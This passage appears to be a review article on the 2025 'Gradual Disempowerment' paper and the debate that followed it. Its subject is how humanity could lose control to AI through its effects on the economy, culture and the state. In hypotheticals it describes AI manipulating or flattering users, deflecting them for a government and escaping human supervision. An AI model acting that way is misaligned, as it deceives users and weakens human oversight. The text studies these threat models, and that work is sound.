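| 3 | If the systems need people less, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want | Conditional prediction |
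| 4 | Where the systems already reward harmful results, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively | Conditional prediction |
| 5 | The systems depend on one another, so trouble in one can make the others worse | Observation, extended into a prediction |
| 6 | If several systems drift together, people would probably lose the ability to command resources or influence events, and perhaps to survive | Prediction, and the conclusion |

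The paper's conclusion depends mainly on the prediction that institutions will drift once they need people less, and on the claim that a loss of human control in one system spreads to others. If it did not spread, people could still vote to fix an economy that had stopped serving them. To illustrate how much this matters, suppose the economy, culture and the state each have a one in ten chance of escaping human control. All three would escape in one case out of a thousand if the chances were independent, but in one case out of ten if they always escaped together. Harmful incentives would make things worse, but the argument does not require them.

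The six claims do not include the prediction that AI will replace people in most roles, which Kulveit and colleagues defend separately for each system. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such accounts also take uninterrupted progress in AI for granted.

Kulveit and colleagues use "alignment" for how well a system satisfies what people want, individually or collectively, and apply it to economies as well as AI. Christiano's definition is about motives, which an economy doesn't have. A well-meaning AI that keeps making things worse is therefore aligned in his sense but badly aligned in theirs. Neither sense implies that a system is ethical. Markets have supplied many things that people now find repugnant, and human demand still sustains a trade in trafficked people.

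### Explicit and implicit alignment

People align an institution explicitly when they set out to change what it does, for example by voting, striking or boycotting a company. Implicit alignment happens without anyone having to campaign for it. A cement company might pay for a clinic for its workers because sick workers can't run a kiln, and the government might repair the roads they use because trade brings in taxes.

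Kulveit and colleagues think people underestimate implicit alignment because nobody has ever seen a society without it. That also makes its importance hard to test.

The two kinds of alignment are more closely linked than their names suggest. A strike works because the company needs the strikers, and a boycott works because the boycotters have money to withhold, which most of them earned by working. If human labour were no longer needed, people would therefore lose much of their explicit influence. Voting is the main exception, since an unemployed person's ballot counts as much as anyone else's, so how much influence people kept would depend largely on whether elections still decided anything.

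Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that states have seized property, revoked rights and committed genocide while relying on people. But that reliance gave people some influence over even the worst states, and systems that failed to support basic human needs eventually collapsed. A state or economy that ran on machines might not have these limits.

### The economy

Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP in the United States, and about 60 per cent of GDP goes to pay for labour. Kulveit and colleagues describe the labour share as remarkably stable for over a century. In most of the economy, people are both the workers and the buyers. Farmers, lorry drivers and baristas provide coffee because they want to earn a living, and their customers can usually pay for it with their own earnings.

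Earlier machines made people more productive or took over narrow tasks such as weaving and arithmetic. A person still has to decide which sums a calculator does. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the economists Korinek and Stiglitz to argue that AI may compete with people at nearly all cognitive work, including making such decisions. Displaced workers then could not move into more complicated jobs, and households would have less to spend unless governments redistributed income on an unprecedented scale.

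AI may also take over decisions about money. Companies might let it choose whom to hire, where to invest and which suppliers to use, and shoppers might buy whatever it recommends. This matters more to the argument than the loss of wages does. If labour's 60 per cent all went to shareholders, people would still own the income and could spend it as they liked. Human demand as a whole would lose its influence over the economy only if AI came to direct the money. That could happen because owners stop deciding how to use it, or because some AI systems effectively own themselves. Kulveit and colleagues cite Alexander's 2016 essay on the ascended economy for the second possibility.

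Kulveit and colleagues described four incentives for companies to adopt AI. The most familiar is the competitive pressure that drives the Production Web. AI workers are also easy to multiply. An employer can copy a trained system for the price of the computing power, but has to wait years for a trained engineer. The law adds to the advantage, because employers of people have to deal with minimum wages, safety standards and social security contributions, and Kulveit and colleagues saw few comparable costs for employers of machines.

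The remaining incentive, which they call anticipatory disinvestment, can take effect before the machines are good enough to replace people. Suppose a school leaver in the cement town expects AI to run the kiln laboratory by the time she qualifies. She doesn't train as a chemist, and the company doesn't offer to pay for her training. A few years later the company can hardly find any chemists to hire, so it has to buy the machine.

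### Culture

Culture here includes beliefs, customs, art and much else that people learn from one another. Kulveit and colleagues treat it as something that evolves. People come up with new versions of a song or a belief, choose among them, and pass on the ones they like. Printing and the internet changed how far ideas travelled, but people still did the inventing and most of the choosing.

AI can take part in every stage, from writing songs and deciding which to recommend to holding the conversations in which people form their opinions. Once machines do much of the choosing, an idea can spread because it suits the machines or the companies that run them, even if it does little for the people who hear it. People may welcome the change, since a machine companion is cheap, patient and available at any hour.

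Until now, a culture has needed living people to carry it, so a belief that stopped its followers from eating or working would soon die out. Cultural evolution has had to keep people economically productive, and therefore alive, but it would lose that constraint once AI made their labour obsolete. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson singled this out as a great point.

Kulveit and colleagues also expect culture to change faster. A sect might once have needed a generation to learn which sermons won converts, whereas a program could test thousands of versions in an afternoon. People often learn to distrust a bad idea by watching what happens to neighbours who adopt it, which can take years. Faster change is not necessarily worse, but it gives people less time to notice which changes are bad for them. This part of the argument is harder to check than the part about the economy because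 there is no standard measure of how much of a culture is human.

### States

Citizens influence states explicitly through elections and protests, and implicitly because states need them as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. AI could weaken both kinds of influence. A state that gets most of its revenue from taxes on AI profits has little incentive to represent its citizens. Evidence from oil states partly supports this concern.

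Automation could also remove the check that human security forces place on a government, as Garfinkel had argued in 2021. In this case intent alignment makes the danger worse for everyone except the government, because machines aligned with the government's intent would follow an order to break a strike, which human forces might refuse.

Law could also become harder for people to use. If AI drafts, interprets and applies the rules, legislators have less reason to keep them short enough for a human reader. A resident who wanted to contest a cement company's permit might need one AI system to explain the law and another to argue the case before a third. Governments would have reasons to accept this, including cheaper administration and rivalry with other states.

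AI could also give states unprecedented influence over how people think and behave. Kulveit and colleagues worry that this would make it harder for people to organise against any of these changes.

### Losing a share and losing a living

In relative disempowerment, people stay well off but lose their share of influence. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer secure basic needs or freedoms.

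Suppose, with invented numbers, that the economy grows a hundredfold while total human spending grows only fivefold. People could live much better than before, even though their spending would have fallen from 70 per cent of the economy to 3.5 per cent. Most of the rest might consist of computing centres and calculations that no human understands or wants. Rapid GDP growth could hide this change. Kulveit and colleagues consider it an enormous loss even if nobody's quality of life declines, because humanity could no longer direct resources towards goals it chooses.

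The cement town could experience either kind of disempowerment:

| System | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | A former kiln worker lives comfortably on a basic income, while nearly all the cement goes into data centres | The data centres outbid households for land and electricity, and the worker can't afford heating |
| Culture | People enjoy excellent films and conversation, but machines produce most of it and decide what becomes popular | People adopt beliefs that ruin their health, and machines go on spreading those beliefs |
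| State | The town votes and has good public services, but its votes hardly affect policy | The state takes people's houses, and no court, election or protest can stop it |

Relative disempowerment may not be stable. Even if total production were abundant, machines might make better use of land and energy than people, which would create pressure to take those resources away from human uses. Supply chains that serve people might also decay as people's share of spending shrinks. Because people need a substantial amount of the world's resources to flourish, Kulveit and colleagues think permanent disempowerment could plausibly end in human extinction.

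### Why one system may fail to rescue another

People have often used one system to correct another. Campaigners against child labour in factories, for example, first turned public opinion and then got parliaments to change the law. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that such rescues would keep working, because the economy, culture and the state would be under pressure at the same time. Their reasoning can be followed through an invented law that makes every cement works employ a minimum number of people:

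1. Automated companies find ways around the law and make more money than their rivals, while workers have less to spend on defending it.
2. The companies put part of the profit into lobbying, and into advertisements that blame the law for expensive housing.
3. AI systems write and select much of what voters read, and the companies pay for many of those systems. Opposition to the law comes to seem like common sense.
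4. Parliament repeals the law. By now the state also gets more revenue from automated companies than from wages, so it has its own reason to help them.
5. The companies automate further, and have more money to spend when the next law comes up.

In the paper's scenario, people in general could lose their influence even if every AI system did what the company or ministry using it intended and nobody wanted that outcome.

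When one system fails, the added burden can also overload the systems that compensate for it, which may themselves be weakening. People who lose their wages depend more on the state for income. If the state stops responding to them, they have to rely on public opinion to put pressure on it, just as machines are taking over much of the discussion.

The loop could in principle run the other way. A state that taxed AI early and shared out the money would have richer citizens, who could pay for campaigns to keep the tax. Kulveit and colleagues describe the links between the systems but don't estimate how strong they are, so they make a good case that decline could reinforce itself but a much weaker case that it probably would.

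### Why aligned AI might not be enough

Kulveit and colleagues write that methods for aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions are "not sufficient". Designers may want something quite different from what users want. The designer of a video service, for example, might intend to keep people watching, and a system that does this perfectly is aligned with that intention even if viewers would rather have stopped. Few people would dispute the claim when it is about designers' intentions. It is harder to say whether humanity could lose control if every AI system tried to do what its *operator* wanted, and answering yes requires several further premises.

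Kulveit and colleagues argue at length for two of their premises: that AI could replace people in nearly all the roles that give them influence, and that institutions serve people because they need human participation. In their summary, they state the second very strongly, attributing the stability of this arrangement *only* to that need. Their argument would still have force if habit, law and conscience also helped keep institutions serving people, but the decline in human influence might then be slower or easier to stop.

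*Gradual disempowerment* says less about whom the machines would serve. In a LessWrong discussion with the same title, one of the paper's authors explained the premise. Individuals develop and deploy relatively little AI. Companies, governments and other structures that try to preserve themselves deploy much more, and these structures are far less aligned with people than they seem. AI loyal to them could help them keep power longer than humans do.

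This is where the "not sufficient" claim is most likely to be true of intent alignment as well. Suppose the cement company's chief executive serves the nine directors. They presumably want to stay in control, so it has a reason to help them do that. But if it instead serves "the company", and over the years this has come to mean growth, it could treat board meetings as an expense without ever disobeying its principal. Christiano's definition allows an institution to be the operator, but it doesn't settle what an institution wants when its members want something else.

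The paper also assumes that loyal AI would not make cooperation easy. Kulveit and colleagues explain why people might fail to coordinate against their own disempowerment, but they don't consider in as much detail what would happen if everyone had a capable AI adviser. In the LessWrong discussion, one of them acknowledged that the paper had not directly addressed the obvious objection that such an adviser would find its user a way out of the race. An author replied that the main question is how hard it would be to coordinate. If it was easy, people might be fine. If it was hard, they might walk into the trap "with eyes wide open". In the same reply, the author allowed that aligning AI with its designers' intentions might be sufficient, which is considerably more cautious than the paper.

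For humans in general to lose influence, the people at the top must lose it too. Otherwise, the outcome is power concentration. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI's work will be too fast, too large in scale and too complicated for people to supervise. They cite Christiano's 2019 writing in support, but the machines in his scenario were untrustworthy. An owner who can't check the work of an intent-aligned machine may still get what they want from it. As in the cement board example, the question is whether that owner has kept control.

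One of the authors later described the misalignment of civilisation as possibly "a second alignment problem", and gave the example of a government that deploys a slightly superhuman AI system for its own use. People disagree over whether the system's basic principles should favour world peace or domestic interests, so it gets a muddled mixture and never manages to arrange global cooperation. Factions inside the government compete to edit the principles, until the system promotes the growth of one particular power structure and everyone else is permanently marginalised.

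The machine in this example can follow its instructions throughout, since the trouble comes from the people who write them. But members of the winning faction may well keep their influence, so the example supports a fear of power concentration at least as well as a fear that everyone will lose control.

### What changed since 2019 and 2021

*Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, presents Christiano's *What failure looks like* as a picture of how misaligned AI could lead humanity to "go out with a whimper". It treats the 2025 paper as further support for that prediction. The endings are similar, but the causes differ. In Christiano's scenario, an adviser manipulates an investor into believing that the investor's money has changed the world. In the 2025 account, the adviser could tell the truth, and the investor could still find that companies and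 governments no longer had much reason to respond to them.

The accounts are closer on harmful incentives. Christiano feared that machines would pursue measurable goals so effectively that those goals would stop being good guides to what people want. Kulveit and colleagues apply a similar idea to whole institutions. If a market already rewards a company for misleading its customers, a better optimiser will mislead them more effectively.

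The 2025 paper gives culture and the state much larger roles than Critch's Production Web does. Critch's governments mostly react to companies, for example by relaxing rules to attract business. Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments would also change from within, because they would need their citizens less. This partly answers Shulman's 2021 suggestion that a few powerful governments with honest AI advisers could step in, since a government that can do without its citizens may be less inclined to protect their influence. But the leaders in Shulman's argument act out of fear for their own lives, and they would have that fear whether or not they needed anybody's labour.

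The idea of implicit alignment also helps explain why competition has not already ruined everyone. Companies and states have needed people in order to compete, and healthy, educated people have usually been an advantage. Kulveit and colleagues give a less complete answer to Christiano's old question about why loyal companies would stop serving their shareholders. They suggest that shareholders' influence could weaken like everyone else's, but they don't trace how a shareholder who receives dividends would reach the point where that money no longer buys what the shareholder wants.

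### Proposed responses

Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. Some of their suggestions are about measuring it. Because GDP can rise while people lose influence, they want researchers to track things such as AI's share of the economy, separately from the shares that go to human workers and human owners. Other possible signs are how much popular culture AI produces and how complex new laws are. These are only proxies, and they might not distinguish a minister who rewrites half of what an AI drafts from one who signs it unread.

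"Gradual Disempowerment" also suggests limiting AI's influence directly. Governments could require a person to make certain critical decisions, restrict AI systems from owning assets, or tax AI revenue and use the money to support people's participation in society. Such rules have the same weakness as the cement boards' rule that a person must read every contract, so they probably need international cooperation. Requiring a person to make a decision can also have no effect if that person just approves whatever the AI recommends.

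Other proposals would strengthen human influence instead, through faster and more representative democratic processes, requirements that people be able to understand what AI systems produce, and better tools for forecasting and bargaining. Kulveit and colleagues also propose AI delegates that would represent people's interests faithfully and keep up with the competition. These would have to be well aligned with the people they represent, so aligned AI is evidently part of the remedy, even if it is not enough.

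Finally, they call for research on aligning whole systems, that is, on how a civilisation's connected institutions could keep serving people who were no longer economically necessary. This proposal is the least developed, but it follows most directly from their argument, because if institutions have served people out of need, someone has to find another reason for them to continue once the need is gone.

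### The conference version

A shorter version appeared in July 2025 in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the main conferences in the field. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) titled it "Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment", which states the paper's conclusion, while the preprint's subtitle, "Systemic Existential Risks from Incremental AI Development", had named its topic.

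The title was blunter partly because ICML required every position paper to state its position in the title. ICML also limited papers to eight pages and asked for a section on alternative views that dealt with serious opposing positions. Reviewers had to judge whether the argument was compelling and deserved wider attention, but they did not have to agree with it, so acceptance is not evidence that they endorsed the conclusion. The submission deadline was 30 January, before most of the public replies to the preprint.

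The changes to the abstract are small. The preprint refers to implicit alignment with human "interests", which the later version changes to "preferences", a word that fits the definition of alignment as satisfying what people want. The preprint also says that AI may pursue harmful outcomes more aggressively to the extent that society already rewards them, whereas the later abstract assumes that such misalignments exist in society and says that AI may amplify them. The lay summary of *Position* reuses the preprint's executive summary, including its statement that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not sufficient.

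## The first replies, January and February 2025

Greenblatt raised the main objection to the paper in its LessWrong comments. He doubted that humanity could lose control in the way Kulveit and colleagues describe if developers solved single-single alignment and the alignment tax was very small. He linked to what Kosoy and Christiano had told Critch in 2021, and admitted that he hadn't read the new paper in detail. One reader found it a bit sad that others were rewarding opinions without arguments. Duvenaud, a co-author of the paper, disagreed and found the discussion valuable. Greenblatt gave his arguments in the exchange that followed.

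### An AI representative for every owner

Besides the familiar point that a loyal AI would help its owner escape races to the bottom, Greenblatt made a more basic argument that doesn't depend on anyone negotiating.

Suppose that everyone who owns something has a loyal AI representative, as capable as any other AI. It invests the owner's money and protects it, while the owner decides what the money is ultimately for. A retired teacher with shares in the cement company may have no idea how a kiln works, but her representative can read every contract the company signs and vote her shares accordingly. Whatever a disloyal system might do to get richer, hers can do too, so she should keep roughly her share of the world's wealth. This relies on the strategy-stealing assumption. Greenblatt knew the objections to it but thought that none of them threatened humanity's survival or control once everyone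 had such a representative. (Davidson later argued along similar lines in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*.)

Greenblatt added the condition that people must also be physically safe from weapons that favour the attacker, such as engineered diseases. He was optimistic about achieving this within a year or two of having vastly superhuman AI, though he thought things could go badly wrong in the meantime.

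Greenblatt also granted some exceptions. Countries or companies that build factories as fast as possible gain an advantage, while everybody suffers from the heat and pollution. In the extreme case, industry could literally boil the oceans and destroy most of the biosphere. He doubted that people would still be failing to coordinate by then, and guessed that going that far would speed up growth by much less than a year, depending on how quickly industry could move into space. He thought it plausible that more than half of all people would die in conflicts during a very fast transition, even without misaligned AI. A few people might also seize most of the power. But in all these cases he expected some humans to stay in control through their representatives. Of the dangers he listed, he thought only misaligned AI seeking power was very likely to leave no human in charge.

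Greenblatt's claim was narrower than "alignment is enough" might suggest. He distinguished between competition that wastes what people have and competition that transfers it to something that isn't human. Corruption and arms races mostly waste it. He accepted that people could in principle waste so much that something else ended up with the power, but he didn't find this very plausible and didn't think the paper had made the case for it.

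### The price of a truce

Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, allowed that alignment might be sufficient but replied that the main question was how hard it would be to coordinate. He feared that it would stay hard because competition happens on many levels at once. For example, if the cement companies agreed to keep human managers, they could still lose business to steel companies, and their country could fall behind its neighbours.

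He gave the example of a government AI whose instructions rival factions keep rewriting. Greenblatt conceded in reply that AI aligned to some arbitrary target, far from what humanity as a whole wants, could cause an existential catastrophe, even if human infighting had produced that target.

Greenblatt and Duvenaud disagreed more about power grabs. Greenblatt considered them a real danger, but one distinct from gradual disempowerment and with different remedies. Duvenaud thought the paper should perhaps have included them. But he argued that the slower things change, the harder it is to tell someone grabbing power from someone trying to grow fast enough to survive. He asked whether starting a company or a political party counts as a power grab.

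In the comments on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the author who had imagined the AI diplomats offered another analogy, in which monkeys live in a valuable forest beside a city. Some of the monkeys have human representatives who earnestly argue for their interests, but other people and organisations in the city care only about their own growth. The representatives can see what is happening, but they can't always create wealth as well as people who have no monkeys to look after, so they become a small and weak constituency. Companies and the government keep bidding for the forest or taxing it. Eventually even the monkeys with index funds have to sell, and then they go broke paying rent.

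The analogy shows how someone with a loyal representative could still lose everything, but it assumes that representing a monkey is a lasting handicap in business and that much of the city works for no monkey. Greenblatt rejected both assumptions. If every human in the city worked for some monkey, monkeys would still own the forest, though it might pass from some monkeys to others.

Greenblatt's picture was unusually detailed. One person in the discussion had spent two years asking people at the major AI laboratories, including founders, what a good future would look like after human-level AI arrives. Almost none of them had thought about it nearly as much as Greenblatt. Greenblatt replied that the laboratories didn't really have plans, though he also thought careful forecasting of this kind was hard and of uncertain use.

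### People who don't want to know

Both sides had assumed that people with good advisers would ask for advice and take it. Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, argued for and against this assumption in a long comment.

Part of him was optimistic and agreed with Greenblatt. He reasoned that people don't want bad things to happen, so they would ask their AI what is coming. If the answer was bad, they would ask what they could do about it, and the AI might suggest new ways of cooperating.

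Arguing the pessimistic side, Byrnes proposed a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom": if people lack wisdom, an AI that tries to satisfy their preferences won't supply it. Someone may prefer not to rock the boat or question a cherished belief, and an AI that respects this is still following the person's preferences, even if the person ends up miserable or dead. Byrnes thought Christiano was wrong to treat such outcomes as proof that the AI was misaligned. When an action has a good result and a bad one, "what the person wants" can also depend on which the AI mentions first.

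An AI could give more weight to the preferences people would endorse after reflection. Byrnes's pessimistic side replied that the wisdom would then come from the developers, who had decided which preferences should count. He also argued that people who were not yet wise would have to choose such an AI over a more flattering one. The AI would be changing its users on purpose, so they would not quite control it, and the developers would have to get it right the first time. His optimistic side had answers to all of this (perhaps the people who build the most powerful AI will be unusually wise), but Byrnes wasn't sure he believed any of them.

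Kulveit said he had gone through similar thoughts before writing about self-unalignment. He thought an AI that kept refining conflicting values could end up almost anywhere, including somewhere very bad. But he noticed that existing AI systems already extrapolate people's values a good deal, and that the results sometimes seem surprisingly sane.

Another commenter thought that Christiano's argument about spending and saving could also apply to people who ignore their AI's advice. Those people would lose influence once, while people who listened would keep theirs. If only 1 per cent listened, human control over the future might fall a hundredfold, which would be terrible but not a total loss. The listeners could also help others get better at listening.

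Byrnes answered that some problems can be solved only if nearly everyone is sensible. If half of the relevant decision-makers let their AI assistants negotiate a treaty to end a race, and the other half think the idea is stupid, the race continues. He gave the example of the early COVID pandemic, when rules in the United States hindered testing for the virus. If half of the officials had asked an AI how to avoid outlawing the tests, and the rest had asked how to follow the letter of the law and not get embarrassed, testing might well have remained illegal.

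He applied this to Christiano's hope that loyal AI chief executives would see trouble coming and coordinate. That plan works only if all the shareholders prefer uncomfortable truths to pleasant short-term results, or all the chief executives are willing to overrule the shareholders who don't. If the boards of nine cement companies accept a truce and the tenth refuses, the nine have to go back to competing.

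Byrnes's answer is convincing about truces, but it doesn't refute Greenblatt's argument about representatives, which was meant to hold without one. A failed treaty may lead to war or a ruined climate and still leave the survivors owning everything. Humans would lose control as a result only if the race gives an advantage to those who give up control. The discussion then turned to whether it does.

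### Two teams and a weekly contest

One defender of the paper saw today's institutions as highly dysfunctional and expected AI to make them worse. They argued that once software can simulate a human meeting in seconds, a company that waits hours or weeks for people to discuss a decision will put itself out of business. Greenblatt did not object to companies handing decisions to AI. He thought the important question was who would ultimately get to spend the profits.

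The defender then offered a simple model:

1. Two teams of humans and AI, A and B, compete. Humans are in charge of both at the start.
2. The humans in A ask their AI to make A as powerful as possible by the end of the week.
3. The humans in B ask for the same, on condition that they are sure to stay in charge.
4. Whichever team has more power at the end of the week survives.

The defender predicted that A would survive, with its humans no longer in power.

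The model makes the argument from competition very clear, but its result depends on assuming that staying in charge reduces a team's power and that the smallest difference in power decides the outcome. If the teams are otherwise equal, B dies even if the condition reduces its power by only a billionth. Greenblatt asked why both teams couldn't survive, and suggested looking at how much power B loses relative to A, and whether the loss happens once or continually.

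A small loss of power that recurs can weaken B far more than a larger loss that happens once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that A and B start with equal power, and that B loses 1 per cent of its power relative to A every week by keeping humans in charge. B then has about 59 per cent of A's power after a year and 35 per cent after two. If B instead loses 10 per cent once, it still has 90 per cent of A's power after a century.

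Greenblatt changed the model to make it more realistic. In the new version, company A wants power for the AI systems descended from its own, and company B wants its humans to control as many resources as possible. Neither knows who is ahead. B is equally likely to be anywhere from three months behind A to three months ahead.

If alignment is solved, B's AI can seek power just as A's does, while deferring to humans about how the resources are eventually used. It also has to keep the humans alive, but that takes very few resources. B wins almost half the time, even if the winner takes everything.

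If alignment is not solved, B might spend an extra month on it, with a 50 per cent chance of success. B still wins after the delay only if its lead is more than a month, which happens in two cases out of six. Its chance of winning with humans still in charge is then 2/6 × 1/2 = 1/6, a third of what it was. Greenblatt accepted that this was bad, but pointed out that the cause was a failure to align AI and a rival that didn't care about keeping control. He thought the underlying disagreement was over whether people have to bear the alignment tax forever or just once.

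The defender had given some reasons to think that the tax would keep coming back. An intent-aligned AI might offer to build a successor that would win the race for its owners if it was aligned, but had only a 90 per cent chance of being so. The AI is honest about this and lets them choose, and in a close race they accept. If they accept seven such offers and nobody repairs the failures, the chance that the latest AI is aligned is below half. People also need good evidence that a system is aligned before they can responsibly trust it. This evidence may take a great deal of work to get even when the system is perfectly aligned, so those who skip the checks will be ahead.

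This is probably the best argument in the exchange that competition can defeat aligned AI, and it follows from Christiano's own remark that an aligned system could build an unaligned one. But some of the AI in the story is misaligned by the end, so the argument shows how a world could lose intent alignment under competitive pressure. It leaves open whether people would lose control if the AI stayed intent-aligned.

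Another commenter doubted that keeping humans alive is cheap, because the land and energy that support one person could support AI that does far more valuable work. Greenblatt replied that feeding everyone costs about 1 per cent of world GDP. The commenter called this a low bar, since letting people live as comfortably as they do now would take something like all of today's GDP. (If the economy grew a hundredfold, that would be 1 per cent of it too, so the real danger is in the years before it has grown.)

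The commenter also compared two companies that each spend $10,000 a month. One pays $5,000 to a human and $5,000 for five AI workers, while the other pays for ten AI workers. The commenter said investors would choose the second. Greenblatt didn't dispute that people might quickly be out of work, but he thought some humans would stay in control and could cheaply support all the others. The commenter concluded that most humans would lose control, perhaps to as few as one to three people, and worried that countries that supported their citizens would then lose to countries that didn't. Greenblatt said the typical person shouldn't find his view reassuring.

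### Who gets the loyal machine?

Greenblatt's whole argument depends on the assumption that AI will be loyal to individual people. Kulveit rejected this and expected AI to act mostly on behalf of companies and states.

Greenblatt agreed that humanity would be in trouble if people aligned all AI to, say, the mission statement of a charity, but he couldn't see why the people in charge would do that. A board would give away its power over a company by putting an AI in charge that served "the company" instead of the directors, and he expected nearly all boards to be too savvy to do so. Shareholders would vote to keep their power for the same selfish reason. If a few organisations did drift, the courts and the rest of the world could deal with them. He found it plausible that powerful people would deceive everyone else, but not that they would fail to ask for advice before their own organisations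 had deceived them.

Kulveit thought this exaggerated how much power individuals have even today. A prime minister or chief executive has private aims, but also serves the logic of the institution, avoids harming its supposed beneficiaries too blatantly and gives in to pressure from all sides. In return, the leader gets money and status. Much of the bargain is unconscious, so leaders sincerely believe they are doing what seems best. If he is right, the cement directors might choose an AI that serves the company's growth and never notice that they had given anything up.

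He also doubted that a helpful AI would be free to help people who were losing influence. In his hypothetical, a user asks an AI about this, and it confirms that the user is losing influence and that only a massive reform of the government would stop the loss. But the AI can't advise on anything that might destabilise the government, because that would be illegal and AI systems loyal to the government are watching it, so it politely offers mental health advice instead.

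The AI in this story isn't intent-aligned with the user, so the story doesn't refute Greenblatt's conditional claim. It does give a reason to think that most people will never have intent-aligned AI. But Greenblatt's argument requires only that some people have it, and the most likely are those who own the machines or write the laws. If only they had it, power would be concentrated in their hands.

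Another reader tried to explain why Kulveit wasn't satisfied with the answer that aligned AI will solve the problem. On this reading, Kulveit expects alignment to improve bit by bit, without ever reaching a point where people can hand everything over to AI. AI might seem perfectly aligned at first, with faults that appear only over decades. Companies might also build systems that are very good at profitable work but poor at noticing slow social dangers, since nobody pays for that. Someone replied that gradual progress can still be fast, so the uncertain period might last only months or a few years.

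### Shell games

In February Kulveit described a year and a half of such conversations in an essay, *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*. He took the term "shell games" from an earlier post about alignment research, where it means that the hard part of the problem is always in some component other than the one under discussion.

In Kulveit's experience, people who hear that workers may lose their economic power answer that the state will redistribute income. If he then says that a state which doesn't need its people's labour or taxes may stop listening to them, they answer that culture and democratic institutions will prevent this. If he says that culture may drift too, they suggest an economic or political solution. Each answer is reasonable on its own, but the paper's point was that the economy, the state and culture weaken together. He found this way of answering especially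 common among experts on one of the three.

The "flinch" is a sudden change of subject. A researcher follows the argument about jobs, then wants to discuss whether machines will ever give better massages than humans, or says the argument is just Christiano's old story about influence-seeking systems. Kulveit thought Greenblatt's comment fit this pattern a little, but wasn't the strongest example.

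Others would leave the problem to future AI. Kulveit replied that people who expect to have a superhuman adviser imagine that it will be their own, when a company or government will build it. He argued that by then, weaker AI will already have changed that company or government and made people less important to it. For such an AI to answer to individuals, he said, society would first have to take a good deal of power away from states and corporations.

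Kulveit also thought incentives discourage people from engaging with the argument. Laboratories made their plans when technical risk seemed to be the main problem. He noticed that *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, is detailed about biology but very vague about how people will matter once the economy no longer needs them. He guessed that fewer than ten economists took the problem seriously.

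The complaint about shell games is fair when someone only names another system, but less fair when they give a reason to expect that system to hold, as Greenblatt did when he argued that shareholders would protect themselves. Several readers also disliked having their motives explained. One said that most people hear a short summary of the argument and think it's wrong. Kulveit said that the paper's introduction takes ten minutes and no great effort to read. A reader who knew the authors and much of the related work replied that he had spent 20 to 30 minutes on the paper and hadn't found it trivial.

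One commenter asked why institutions haven't abandoned the many people whom modern economies already support but who don't work, pay taxes or vote. Someone answered that the people who do take part care about those who don't, who are often their relatives. This suggests that some of the support the paper attributes to institutions' need for people comes from affection instead. It also suggests that dependants are protected only as long as the people who care about them still have influence.

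Many readers wanted a story. A commenter under the original paper asked for even a caricature in which each step is plausible and power ends up with AI that serves no human's values, rather than with shareholders, dictators or corrupt politicians. They asked how shareholders would lose their purchasing power, and why no politician would win an election by pointing out that people were starving while the economy built gold statues for AI gods. The commenter expected owners to keep control unless some powerful society gave AI systems rights such as owning property before they were reliably aligned. One of the paper's authors replied that the assumption that no powerful society would do this was the commenter's most important, and the one he expected to fail first. That is a significant admission, because a ban on AI ownership would then do much to keep people in control.

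### "When were humans ever in control?"

The economist Tyler Cowen called the paper one of the smarter arguments he had seen, but was very far from convinced. In *Gradual Empowerment?*, on the blog Marginal Revolution, he asked when humans had ever been in control. He added that people were already cloning DeepSeek, a Chinese AI model, for very little money. He saw no reason why the future shouldn't be fairly decentralised, with many human owners and plenty of checks and balances.

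Cowen's main argument was that even before AI, anyone would have been nearly helpless if the rest of society had united against them. This hardly ever happens, except to extreme criminals, because society doesn't collude that well. Rich people don't collude much across borders either, and Cowen thought AI systems in China and America were unlikely to. If the paper had tried to model worldwide collusion among AI systems, he expected the results to favour "checks and balances forever".

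Mowshowitz defended the paper in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, and thought Cowen had answered an argument nobody had made. In the paper's scenario, AIs don't need to collude, revolt or even misunderstand their instructions. People would have to act together to keep control, and they would find that very hard. Mowshowitz granted that no single body had ever been in charge, but said that people have been the most powerful decision-makers on the planet, and that systems that failed them too badly broke down or had to change.

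Mowshowitz is clearly right about collusion. Cowen's point about ownership is harder to dismiss, and Mowshowitz answered it by adding an assumption that the paper doesn't state. He expects owners to stop supervising their AIs, because an AI will achieve more of its owner's goal if it can gather resources unsupervised, and owners who insist on supervision will lose to those who don't. He argued that this would happen even if everyone had a superintelligent AI that obeyed only them, and that checks and balances among these AIs would protect people no more than checks and balances among humans protect monkeys.

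But if the freed AI remains aligned, its owner's goal still shapes the future, though the owner loses the chance to change that goal. Christiano's "flexible influence" of 2019 was meant to include that chance, so Mowshowitz's assumption does describe a real loss. This differs from the loss in the monkey comparison, where the powerful side isn't working for the weaker one at all.

A commenter on Mowshowitz's essay thought that a suitable kind of AI would avoid even this by acting as an extension of its user, like artificial legs. Most people, the commenter thought, imagine AI as more like servants carrying the user in a chair. Greenblatt agreed with the commenter but noted that the paper did not.

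Mowshowitz called avoiding AI takeover and catastrophic misuse "Phase 1", and staying in control afterwards "Phase 2". He thought most of the paper's remedies would fail in Phase 2. If the law required a human to own each business, for example, AI systems could find people willing to sign whatever they were given. He saw some hope in first aligning a superhuman AI and then asking it how to prevent gradual disempowerment. But he didn't want this to be anyone's first choice, because by the time such an AI could answer, people might have taken irreversible steps, such as making the most powerful systems available to everyone.

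## Mid-2025 to 2026: misalignment, power concentration or a third kind of risk

Mowshowitz treated gradual disempowerment as the problem that remains once people have avoided AI takeover and catastrophic misuse. Tom Davidson doubted that much of a problem would remain. After a couple of days with the paper, he concluded in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that the most convincing versions of the scenario either rely on misaligned AI or end with power concentrated among a few humans.

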